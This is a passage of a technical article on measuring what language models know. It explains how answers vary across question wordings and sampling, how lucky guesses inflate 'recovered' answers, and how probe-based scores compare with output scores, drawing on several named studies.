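Srikanth and colleagues developed the method for reasoning tasks, not factual recall. In one of their two tasks, the model reads a situation, a conclusion and new information, and decides whether the information strengthens or weakens the conclusion. For example, the situation is that a woman is throwing a bowling ball, the conclusion is that she is getting a strike, and the new information is that the ball falls in the gutter first. In the other task, the model chooses the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of events.

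Crowdworkers reworded 1,000 of these problems, and the researchers accepted 7,782 rewordings, about eight per problem. A rewording had to keep the right answer and fit the same situation, but it could add small details. For example, "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". Some of the measured variance may therefore come from small changes in meaning.

These are the results for one of the four datasets, where guessing would score 50%. The last column applies the formula above to the published figures:

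| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Wording share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores most word order) | 52.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| BiLSTM (an older type of network) | 60.4% | 74.2% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.5% | 84.1% | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie, prompted with examples | 51.3% | 88.0% | 24% |

Correcting Srikanth and colleagues' formula for small samples would raise each wording share by about a seventh. RoBERTa and the bag-of-words model have the same wording share, although their accuracies differ by 32 points. On the task of choosing an explanation, the bag-of-words model was 100% consistent and 52.4% accurate, presumably because it made the same choice every time.

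The comparison between RoBERTa and DeBERTa is shaky. The researchers chose problems on which RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer ranged evenly from low to high, then reweighted the results to match an ordinary test set. Before reweighting, DeBERTa was more consistent than RoBERTa (82.8% versus 74.8%).

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of general text, made RoBERTa more accurate and more consistent throughout the range tested, from 1 million to about 30 billion tokens. The wording share hardly changed beyond 100 million tokens. Fine-tuning, the later training on examples of the task itself, reduced consistency. Models fine-tuned on 5% of the examples or less gave every problem the same answer, so they were highly consistent but about 50% accurate. With more examples, they began to distinguish between problems, and their consistency fell.

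RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four datasets. The human paraphrases were more varied, so a test that relies on machine-written ones may underestimate how much wording affects the answers real users get.

### Applying the split to factual questions

The method works for any task marked right or wrong, but it misses more inconsistency on factual questions than on questions with only two possible answers. With two possible answers, two wrong answers to the same question must be the same. On a factual question, a model might answer "Sydney" to one wording and "Melbourne" to another, and if both are wrong, the pair counts as consistent. The measure also doesn't count switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which accounted for much of the mismatch on SimpleQA.

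In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used the same split on multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But these changes included typos, deleted words and rows of quotation marks as well as paraphrases. Paraphrases alone lowered average accuracy by at most about 1.2 points in every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7. These averages don't show how much of the variance came from paraphrases, because an average can hide many changes in the scores on individual questions.

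*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a much smaller figure for MMLU, where prompt effects explained only 2.7% of the variance of a model's average score. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts. But if a wording helps on some questions and hurts on others, the effects largely cancel out in the average, even though they count in full towards the variance of individual marks. Messing's prompts also left the text of the questions unchanged.

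*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) separately estimated how the question and the prompt template affect a model's chance of answering a factual question correctly. For three small models, a template one standard deviation easier than average would raise a 50% chance of a right answer to between 74% and 82%. The paper presents these estimates as approximate, and they depend partly on the statistical model's assumptions.

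### Separating wording from sampling noise

Up to this point, each wording has had one answer, but sampled answers can differ from run to run. Suppose two models each answer four wordings of a question ten times, with these numbers of right answers:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose model A answers some wordings of a question correctly every time and others incorrectly every time, while model B is equally unreliable in every wording. With only one run per wording, both models would typically show a mix of right and wrong marks, and splitting the variation into wording and sampling effects would attribute all of it to wording. That would be correct for model A but wrong for model B, whose marks vary only because of sampling.

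Repeating each wording makes it possible to split the variance three ways. Let pᵢⱼ be the chance that a sampled answer to wording j of fact i is right, and let θᵢ be the mean of these chances over the fact's wordings. Then

A(1 − A) = mean of (θᵢ − A)² + mean of (pᵢⱼ − θᵢ)² + mean of pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)

total variance = facts + wordings + repeats

In their follow-up study, Faghih and colleagues had four models answer each of seven wordings of every question five times at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. On TruthfulQA, two answers by Qwen-3 8B got different marks 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it differed.

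The chance that two marks differ is twice the variance, so these figures can be halved. Repeats have a variance of 0.033, and wordings and repeats together have 0.086, which leaves 0.053 for wordings. In the earlier study, Qwen-3 8B's average accuracy on TruthfulQA was about 50%. If it was similar here, the total variance was about 0.25:

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.164 | 66% |
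| Wordings | 0.053 | 21% |
| Repeats | 0.033 | 13% |

Without repeated runs of each prompt, the wording share would have appeared to be 34%, not 21%. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe their prompt share as an upper limit.

If the examiner averages r runs of each wording, the variance of those averages still includes the repeat variance divided by r. With five runs, Qwen-3 8B's wording variance would come out at about 0.060 instead of 0.053. Comparing pairs of answers, as above, avoids this overestimate.

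In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark that Faghih and colleagues tested, answers varied more across different wordings of a question than across repeats of the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right and so had very little variance to divide between wording and repetition.

It is a mistake to repeat a question many times without rewording it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both split variance into differences between questions and sampling noise. With only one wording per question, this split cannot distinguish a badly worded question from a hard one. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to using models as raters, makes the similar point that agreement between repeated runs shows only that the ratings are stable for that prompt and model.

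A low wording share can also be misleading when a model's answers are very noisy. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) divides the variation in open-ended estimates, on subjects such as travel and personal finance, into shares for the content of the question, its wording, and repeats of the same prompt. It used ten paraphrases of each question and 25 answers to each paraphrase. For the two smallest of the five models, wording and content both had low shares because most of the variation was between repeats.

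#### Why greedy decoding does not settle it

Greedy decoding should remove sampling noise, but small differences in how the software runs can still change an answer. When Faghih and colleagues reran four models on GSM8K with identical settings, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the marks changed.

The larger problem, as Messing notes, is that greedy decoding hides how uncertain the model was. It selects the most probable answer however small the lead, so a slight change in probabilities can change whether the model is marked right or wrong. In the DirectX example, BERT gave the right answer a probability of about 11% in two wordings, but that answer ranked first in only one of them.

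If the examiner marks BERT's top (greedy) answer, the answer is wrong for one wording and right for the other, which gives a variance of 0.25, all of it from wording. If the examiner samples answers instead, the chance of a right answer is 11% for both wordings, so the whole variance of about 0.10 comes from differences between repeated samples of the same wording. The share of variance due to wording is therefore not comparable between greedy and sampled answers, even for the same model and questions.

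### A high wording share does not show knowledge

Given enough wordings, a model that knows none of the facts in a four-option test, and whose guesses depend arbitrarily on the wording, will get each fact right about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy doesn't differ between facts, so the wording share is 1. The share is also 1 for the model that got every fact right in 80% of its wordings, even though that model probably knew most of the facts.

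Guesses can also be stable across wordings. GPT-3 Curie scored close to chance in the table above but had the lowest wording share, because it often gave the same answer to every wording of a problem. The wording share of a model that knows nothing can therefore be high or low. To draw any conclusion about knowledge, the examiner also needs to know how far the model's accuracy is above chance.

This weakens Faghih and colleagues' view that a right answer to at least one wording is a sign of knowledge. Given enough wordings, the guessing model would meet that standard for most facts. The share is also the same whether one bad template fails for every fact or each fact fails in a different wording.

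The wording share also depends on the choice of questions. If a model gets each of 100 facts right in 80% of its wordings, the wording share is 1. If we add 100 obscure facts that the model never gets right, average accuracy falls to 40%, the total variance rises to 0.24, and the variance within facts averages 0.08. The wording share drops to a third, although the model's sensitivity to wording on the original 100 facts has not changed. Comparing models by wording share therefore makes sense only when they answer the same questions.

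## Telling recovered knowledge from lucky guesses

When a model answers a question wrongly in one wording and correctly in another, the second wording may have helped it retrieve a stored fact, or the model may have made a lucky guess. Testing more wordings makes both more likely.

Suppose a model that lacks a fact still has a chance g of guessing it in each wording, and the guesses are independent. The chance that at least one of k wordings gets the right answer is then

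1 − (1 − g)ᵏ

| Chance of a right guess per wording | At least one in 10 wordings | At least one in 30 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 25% (four options) | 94% | over 99.9% |

With a 10% chance per wording and thirty wordings, any-wording accuracy would credit the model with nearly every fact it lacks.

Models don't guess evenly, so they can be right by luck even when they write their own answers. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%, and a model that guesses Paris as the birthplace of every French politician will often be right. Faghih and colleagues argue that luck hardly matters for written answers, because a model that knows only that the capital of France is a city has thousands of cities to choose from. But the number of cities matters less when the model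 favors a few of them.

The evidence that recovered answers reflect knowledge rather than luck is stronger on SimpleQA than on TruthfulQA. When Qwen-3 1.7B reasoned first on SimpleQA, it attempted an answer about 78% of the time, yet of the questions it had failed in the original wording, it answered only 4.0% correctly in any wording. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 20.4%. GPT-4.1 may be a better guesser because it knows more about the subjects, but luck probably doesn't explain most of its recovered answers. TruthfulQA is easier to guess. Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model, recovered 21.6% of its failures there when it reasoned first, compared with 0.9% on SimpleQA. Many TruthfulQA questions are about myths, and a model can get some of them right just by denying that anything unusual happens.

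Even rare lucky guesses matter if most of the facts are missing. For example, a model might give 1,000 wrong answers, of which 200 involve stored facts and 800 involve missing ones. If ten wordings recover 180 of the stored facts, and the model has a 1% chance of guessing each missing fact correctly with each wording, it will also guess about 76 of the missing facts. Lucky guesses would then make up about 30% of the recovered answers.

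### When guesses repeat

The formula above assumes that the guesses are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on code generation, likewise warns that the any-of-k formula is valid only if every attempt is an independent draw from the model's answers to one prompt. Greedy answers to different wordings don't meet this condition. A model that guesses London for one wording will probably guess it for several others.

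If the model makes the same guess in every wording, its chance of being right stays at 10% however many wordings the examiner adds. If thirty wordings fall into three groups, and the model repeats its guess within each group, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Dependence can also work the other way. If there are ten equally likely candidates and each of ten wordings draws out a different one, the model is certain to hit the right answer. In general,

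g ≤ chance of at least one right answer ≤ k × g (and never more than 1)

If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly on each of ten wordings, its chance of guessing correctly at least once can be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how the guesses are correlated. An examiner therefore has to measure how often guessing produces a correct answer, because it can't be calculated from the per-wording chance alone.

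### Kim and colleagues' recovery test

Kim and colleagues use the any-wording rule to sort errors made by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on closed-book questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model failed the original question but answered at least one equivalent prompt correctly. If the model answered none of the prompts correctly, they call the error expressed uncertainty when it voiced doubt at least once, and a confabulation when it never did.

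"Semantic illusion" is a term from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

The equivalent prompts combine up to 30 paraphrases with three instructions, such as one asking for only a short answer, and five decoding settings, four of which use random sampling. A second version of the test adds an instruction that lets the model say "I don't know". With ten paraphrases, semantic illusions made up just over 60% of the errors in both versions, but in the second version, most confabulations were replaced by expressions of uncertainty.

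A single answer can determine which of these labels applies. If a model answers a question correctly once and says "I don't know" every other time, its answers count as a semantic illusion, because a correct answer takes priority over any number of doubtful ones. Likewise, one doubtful answer is enough to change the label from confabulation to expressed uncertainty.

A model also has many chances to pass the test by luck. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 prompts per question. If the answers were independent, a model with a 1% chance of guessing right on each prompt would succeed at least once on 78% of questions. The answers are far from independent, since many of the prompts differ only in their decoding settings, but the model still gets far more chances than ten paraphrases alone would give it.

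#### Why ten paraphrases seemed enough

Kim and colleagues compared labels from smaller subsets of the 30 paraphrases with labels from the full set. Cohen's kappa reached roughly 0.8 with about ten paraphrases. The labels were also fairly stable under random sampling. Llama's labels agreed 85% of the time, even though its text was identical only 34% of the time.

They therefore recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy decoding or a low temperature, which also gives the model fewer chances to guess. They treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, since adding a prompt can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse.

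This shows that the labels are repeatable, but not that they identify knowledge. Some agreement is built in because the full set contains the smaller ones. Labels that come from guessing would also stabilize as wordings are added. If a model has a 30% chance of guessing the correct answer in each wording, the error would be labeled a semantic illusion 97% of the time with ten independent wordings, and almost every time with thirty.

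#### Whether the paraphrases gave hints

A paraphrase could also correct an error by giving away part of the answer. To check this, Kim and colleagues compared the probability the model gave the right answer A after a paraphrase V and after the original question Q:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

The differences centred on zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so hints are unlikely to explain why only the semantic illusions ever received correct answers. The check doesn't rule out guessing, though, because a model can guess correctly without a hint.

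It also suggests that a typical paraphrase made the right answer no more probable than the original question did. If so, many recoveries may have come from random sampling or from a wrong answer losing probability. The latter happened in the DirectX example.

### Could guessing explain the recoveries?

For most semantic illusions, the models answered correctly only occasionally. The median share of variants answered correctly was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four out of thirty. A model that guessed correctly 15% of the time would get similar results. Kim and colleagues even asked for the model's "best guess" in their prompt template, which they adapted from SimpleQA.

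A single guessing rate for all questions does not fit the data well. With a 15% chance of a correct guess on each of 150 independent prompts, guessing would recover practically every error, but more than a third were never recovered. However, some answers are much easier to guess than others, so a mixture of guessable and unguessable questions could produce both the low medians and the unrecovered errors.

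Real but unreliable knowledge would also produce low success rates, because the test includes only questions that the model failed in the original wording. This excludes most facts that the model retrieves in nearly every wording. If success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the median would be 50% across all questions but 29% among the failed ones. The medians alone therefore can't distinguish unreliable knowledge from lucky guesses.

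#### What the correction rates add

Kim and colleagues also address the objection that the labels are circular. Confabulations are by definition the errors that no tested prompt corrects, so prompt-based remedies would be expected to fail on them. To show that the labels predict something new, they tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. They gave the methods only the original prompt, not the paraphrases or the labels.

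Among methods that estimate the model's uncertainty, the average correction rate was 29.5% for the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% for confabulations. When the labelling included the "I don't know" instruction, the rates were 30.4% and 2.2%. The gap also appeared with methods that don't paraphrase.

This answers the charge of circularity well, but it doesn't separate knowledge from luck. If an answer is easy to guess, any method that makes the model answer again gives it another chance to guess. The 29.5% is higher than the median success rates of 13% and 17%, which is some evidence that the methods did more than give the model another guess. But a few questions with high success rates could pull the mean well above the median. A fairer baseline would be the correction rate from asking again with a randomly chosen paraphrase.

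The confabulation label doesn't reliably indicate a missing fact either. Methods that supply outside information should be able to fix missing facts, but they corrected only about 20% of confabulations, a smaller share than for semantic illusions. These methods may often have supplied the wrong information. Some answers may also have been labeled confabulations because the answer key was wrong or the grading was too strict, which no information given to the model can fix.

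The test is still a useful first step because it takes so little effort. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers, 11% of the total, had not checked whether a different prompt would correct the errors.

### Requiring more than one right answer

Counting a fact as recovered only if the model answers correctly under several wordings makes it less likely that a lucky guess will count. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows why one correct answer is not enough. Qwen2.5 7B was given a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers among them, and after 8,192 attempts per problem it had solved every one at least once.

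They propose counting a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts succeed. On unfamiliar problems of five kinds, the same model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. If G(τ) is the share of problems that meet the threshold τ, then for independent attempts

any-of-k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ × G(τ) dτ

Any-of-k is thus a weighted average over all thresholds, with much more weight on the lowest ones. Half of the weight falls on thresholds below 6.7% with ten attempts, and below 2.3% with thirty. Adding wordings therefore makes any-wording accuracy depend more on answers the model almost never gives.

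Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, calculated how often a model that guesses at random among five options would reach different counts in ten trials:

| Right answers out of 10 | Chance from random guessing |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 89% |
| At least 3 | 32% |
| At least 5 | 3.3% |
| At least 6 | 0.6% |
| All 10 | 0.00001% |

They treat only a perfect record as a sign of real knowledge, and argue that a guesser would need a success rate of about 99.99% to achieve one. That is roughly the rate needed to achieve it every time, but a model that is right 90% of the time would still have a perfect record on 35% of questions. Their tests also varied the answer options rather than the wording of the question, and some versions left only two options, so guessing would have worked more often than the table suggests.

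#### Choosing the minimum count

The right minimum depends on how easy the answers are to guess. As an illustration, suppose that guesses succeed 10% of the time and that fewer than 5% of missing facts should pass. With independent wordings, the examiner would have to require four right answers out of ten, or seven out of thirty:

| Chance of a right answer per wording | At least 1 of 10 | At least 4 of 10 | At least 1 of 30 | At least 7 of 30 |
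|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | under 0.1% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 1% | 96% | 3% |
| 30% | 97% | 35% | over 99.9% | 84% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 83% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

Ten wordings may give stable labels under Kim and colleagues' rule, but they are too few for this rule. A model that retrieves a fact in 30% of wordings would pass 35% of the time with ten wordings and 84% of the time with thirty.

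More than half of Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions would score below seven out of thirty, since the medians were about five and four. Those scores would be too weak to rule out luck, but they wouldn't show that the facts were missing. If guesses succeeded 1% of the time, two right answers out of thirty would be enough to rule out luck, and most of the semantic illusions would pass.

Requiring a minimum number of correct answers does little to rule out lucky guesses when the model repeats the same guess. If it gives the same guess in every wording and has a 10% chance of being right, it will get all thirty wordings right for 10% of the facts it lacks. Compared with independent guesses, repeated guesses are less likely to include a correct answer but far more likely to be correct in every wording.

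### Requiring the right answer to be the most frequent

Another option is to count a fact as recovered only if the right answer is the model's most common answer across wordings. Faghih and colleagues' results for TruthfulQA give an idea of how much difference this makes. The table shows what share of the questions that each model failed in the original wording it recovered under two rules:

| Model | Right in at least one wording | "Right" is the most common mark |
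|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 41.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 44.1% | 11.3% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 30.4% | 5.1% |

The stricter rule removes about two thirds of the recoveries for GPT-4o and five sixths for Qwen-3 0.6B. A vote on the answers themselves would give figures between the two columns.

This rule can reject real knowledge when a model has learned both a popular myth and its correction but repeats the myth for most wordings of the question. It can also accept a guess if the model makes the same one every time.

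### Comparing the right answer with a matched wrong one

A more direct way to estimate luck is to check how often the model "recovers" a wrong answer that was about as easy to guess. The version described here is an illustration, not a published test, but similar methods have been published. Gekhman and colleagues require right answers to score higher than plausible wrong ones, and Janeiro and colleagues compare the right answer with wrong options, each in its best phrasing.

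Suppose a model says that Einstein was born in Munich. The right answer is Ulm, and a suitable wrong answer to match with it might be Heilbronn, a city of similar size in the same part of Germany. The match must not be Munich, because the model has already given that answer. The examiner asks the question in thirty wordings and notes whether Ulm ever appears and whether Heilbronn does.

One question says little, but a large set gives an estimate. Suppose the right answer appears at least once for 60% of the failed questions and the matched wrong answer for 35%. If luck finds the right answer to 35% of the missing facts, and r is the share of failed questions that the model recovers through knowledge, then

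0.60 = r + (1 − r) × 0.35

which gives r = 38%. The estimate is only as good as the matching. If the wrong answers are too obscure, the model will rarely name them, and luck will seem rarer than it is.

It takes less work to use the answers to other questions in the set than to pick wrong answers by hand. For a question about where a French painter was born, the examiner could check how often the model's thirty answers include the birthplace of a different French painter. This also accounts for the model's tendency to name Paris.

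### When a right answer comes from a cue

Some guesses are systematic. A model may say that the writer Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden because it learned this fact, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, developed PRISM, a method for building datasets that separate these cases. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, using ParaRel templates for seven relations.

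The researchers treat an answer as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the prompt. A plausible answer that reaches the top three for only one wording counts as guesswork. An answer counts as exact recall only if it is confident and correct, its subject is well known (judged by Wikipedia page views), and the researchers' filters find no simple cue that could explain it.

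To get answers that could not come from recall, they used invented subjects, mostly from name generators for fantasy games and various nationalities, and checked that the names did not appear in the database Wikidata. GPT-2 XL often gave confident answers anyway:

| Prompt | Answer | Likely cue |
|---|---|---|
| Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of | Japan | The name sounds Japanese |
| Balo Windhair has a citizenship of | Canada | The prompt itself favours Canada |
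| Olre Hellspirit was originally from | Hell | The answer is part of the name |

To detect name cues, Saynova and colleagues ask the model to complete "[X] is a common name in the following country:", with a similar prompt for cities. If the model's original answer is among the top ten completions, they mark it as possibly based on the name. To detect prompt bias, they replace the subject with a pronoun, as in "It is the capital city of", and again look for the original answer in the top ten. They also check for text shared by the subject and the answer.

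They then applied the filters to 1,209 facts from CounterFact, a dataset widely used to study how models recall facts. GPT-2 XL had completed all 1,209 correctly, but 510 of the answers could have come from a cue. Prompt bias alone could explain 335, the name alone 155, and both applied to the other 20. One example was "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", which the model completed with Italy. After also removing subjects with few page views, Saynova and colleagues considered only about 478 answers likely to be exact recall.

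The filters are imprecise. A model may know a fact even if a cue would have led to the same answer, so 510 is not a count of facts that GPT-2 XL lacked. The filters also miss some cues. They left 1,771 of the model's confident answers about invented subjects unexplained, including one that linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, presumably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

#### How cues affect recovered answers

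A guess based on a name can pass both the minimum-count and the most-frequent-answer tests because the name appears in every wording of the question. A Swedish-sounding name, for example, suggests Sweden however the question is phrased. A matched wrong answer helps detect such guesses only if the name suggests it too, so for a question about Lindgren's birthplace, the wrong answer would have to be another place in Sweden.

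Prompt bias can make an error look recoverable. If one template favours London regardless of the subject and another favours Paris, switching from the first to the second will "correct" the model's answer for everyone born in Paris. In the DirectX example, an examiner could check for this by asking BERT to complete "It is created by ___". If the answer is still Microsoft, then getting the right answer after changing "developed by" to "created by" is weak evidence that BERT retrieved a fact about DirectX.

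Some evidence suggests that a model computes its answer differently when it recalls a fact than when it relies on cues. Saynova and colleagues used causal tracing, which scrambles the model's representation of the subject and then restores its internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. From the results, a small classifier could distinguish exact recall, cues, guesswork and ordinary text completion with 73% to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. But the exact-recall examples had well-known subjects and the cue examples had invented ones, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise familiar names.

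Invented subjects can also help check recovered answers directly. An examiner could replace Lindgren with an invented writer who has a Swedish-sounding name and ask the same questions. If the model answers "Sweden" for about as many wordings of the question as before, its answers about Lindgren are no evidence that it has learned where she was born. Asking for the town would be a better test, because a Swedish name gives little clue to the town.

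## Comparing combined answers with what a probe reads inside the model

All the scores so far are based on the model's output. The next step is to compare the best of them with the score from a probe, which reads the model's internal state. If the probe scored much higher, that would suggest the model contains more factual knowledge than its answers show, unless the question used in the comparison was poorly worded.

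### How Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap

In March 2025, Gekhman and colleagues measured the gap in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions per model on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and each question has one clear answer.

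For each question, they collected the greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers. The answer from the key was missing for 64% of the questions, so they added it. They then used another model, Qwen2.5 14B, to judge which answers were correct. Its accuracy was above 99% in a human check. Exact match would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation.

Their measure of knowledge, the share of answer pairs ranked correctly, can be written as K:

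K(wording) = pairs ranked correctly ÷ (correct answers × wrong answers)

K(fact) = mean of K(wording) over all wordings

A random ranking gets about 0.5, so a K of 0.5 does not mean that the model has half of the knowledge. K also depends on how the examiner scores the answers. Gekhman and colleagues compared three external scores with a probe:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| P(a \| q) | Probability that the model writes the answer |
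| Length-normalised P(a \| q) | The same, as a geometric mean per token |
| P(True) | Probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked |
| Probe | Output of a classifier that receives the model's hidden state |

For P(True), the prompt gives the question and a proposed answer, and asks whether that answer is A (correct) or B (incorrect). The score is the probability of A divided by the total probability of A and B. The score measures whether the model can recognise a right answer, which may be easier than producing one.

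The probe is a linear classifier that takes one layer's hidden state after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and used only questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to recognise which questions the model can answer, rather than which answers are right.

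The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and P(True) was always the best external score. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than P(True)'s in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. It was smallest for Llama because P(True) did well on that model.

For 7.2% of questions, or about 120 per model, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct and the model gave the answer in the key a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. Questions about spouses, for instance, probably had more than a hundred distinct candidate answers each.

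The probe's better ranking improved accuracy only slightly. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to pick one of the 1,000 sampled answers, the chosen answer was right 23.7% of the time, compared with 22.3% for the most probable answer. Adding the answer key's answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. They don't report the accuracy of picking answers by P(True), the strongest external score.

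The set-up favours the probe in some ways. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas P(True) used a single prompt without solved examples. The model also generated the wrong candidates itself, so P(a | q) tends to rate them highly. If the right answer never came up in 1,000 samples, P(a | q) will rank it below most of the wrong ones almost by construction. This affects P(True) less, because P(True) does not depend on how likely the model is to generate an answer.

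### Four templates for 1,700 questions

The experiment used only one wording per question, although K is defined as an average over all of them. Since the questions came from templates, the whole study rests on four wordings:

- Who is [X] married to?
- Which company is [X] produced by?
- What music label is [X] represented by?
- Who is the author of [X]?

A template poorly suited to a model would affect more than 400 questions at once, and most people would not phrase the question as "Which company is [X] produced by?"

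P(True) can also depend on the wording of the instruction to judge the answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested two versions of such an instruction and found that the choice affected results in some settings, especially on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Gekhman and colleagues did not optimise their answering prompts, and acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might do much better.

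### What combining wordings can change

The effect of more wordings on the gap depends on how the examiner combines them. In this made-up example, an external score and a probe each rate three possible capitals of Australia in three wordings:

| Score and answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External: Canberra (right) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| External: Sydney | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
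| External: Melbourne | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Probe: Canberra (right) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Probe: Sydney | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| Probe: Melbourne | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.43 |

The external score makes a different mistake in wordings 1 and 3. Suppose there is also a second fact, the capital of Turkey, on which it makes the same mistake every time: it always ranks Istanbul first, Ankara second and Izmir third. The probe always puts Ankara first. Averaged over the two facts, K comes out as follows:

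| Rule | External | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Wording 2 only | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Wording 3 only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average K over the wordings | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Average the scores, then rank | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Best wording for each fact | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Share of facts ranked perfectly in every wording | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

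#### Averaging K

The gap in average K is the average of the gaps for the single wordings, (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.33. An examiner who picks one wording at random should expect the same gap. Averaging therefore protects against an unlucky choice, such as wording 1, but doesn't tend to close the gap.

Gekhman and colleagues' definition uses this rule. If they had applied it to many wordings, their result would have changed only to the extent that their four templates were unusually bad or unusually good for the external scores compared with the probe.

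#### Pooling the scores

An examiner can instead average each answer's scores over the wordings and rank the answers once. In the example, this corrects the external ranking for Australia, because the mistakes differ between wordings and cancel out. It doesn't correct the ranking for Turkey, where the mistake is the same each time.

A simple model shows how much pooling could matter. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one varies between wordings according to a bell curve. Let d be the average lead divided by its standard deviation, k the number of wordings and ρ the correlation between the variations in any two wordings. The chance that the pooled scores put the pair in the right order is

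Φ(d ÷ √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 0.5 for the external score and d = 1 for the probe, the results are:

| Wordings pooled | External | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 84% | 15 points |
| 2, independent | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
| 10, independent | 94% | 99.9% | 6 points |
| 10, with a correlation of 0.5 | 75% | 91% | 16 points |

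Pooling ten wordings cuts the gap between the answer and probe scores by more than half when the wordings vary independently. When half of the variation is common to all the wordings, pooling improves both scores but leaves the gap about the same. A model's mistakes often repeat across wordings, so pooling may not eliminate the gap.

#### Picking the best wording

Choosing the best wording for each fact also shrinks the gap in the example, but making that choice requires the answer key, and it rewards luck in the same way as any-wording accuracy. With one right answer and two wrong ones, random rankings would put the right answer first for at least one of ten independent wordings 98% of the time. Both scores would then be close to perfect and the gap close to zero, even if neither contained any information.

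It is better to choose the wording for each relation using facts separate from those being scored, as Jiang and colleagues did for their prompts. Gekhman and colleagues already set aside some questions to choose the probe's layer, and those questions could also be used to choose the wording.

#### Requiring a perfect ranking every time

Gekhman and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which counts a fact only if every pair is in the right order. As with every-wording accuracy, adding wordings can lower this measure but never raise it, for both the probe and the external scores. The gap between them can grow or shrink. In the example it grows to 0.50, but with enough wordings both scores could reach zero, leaving no gap.

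#### Treating the probe the same way

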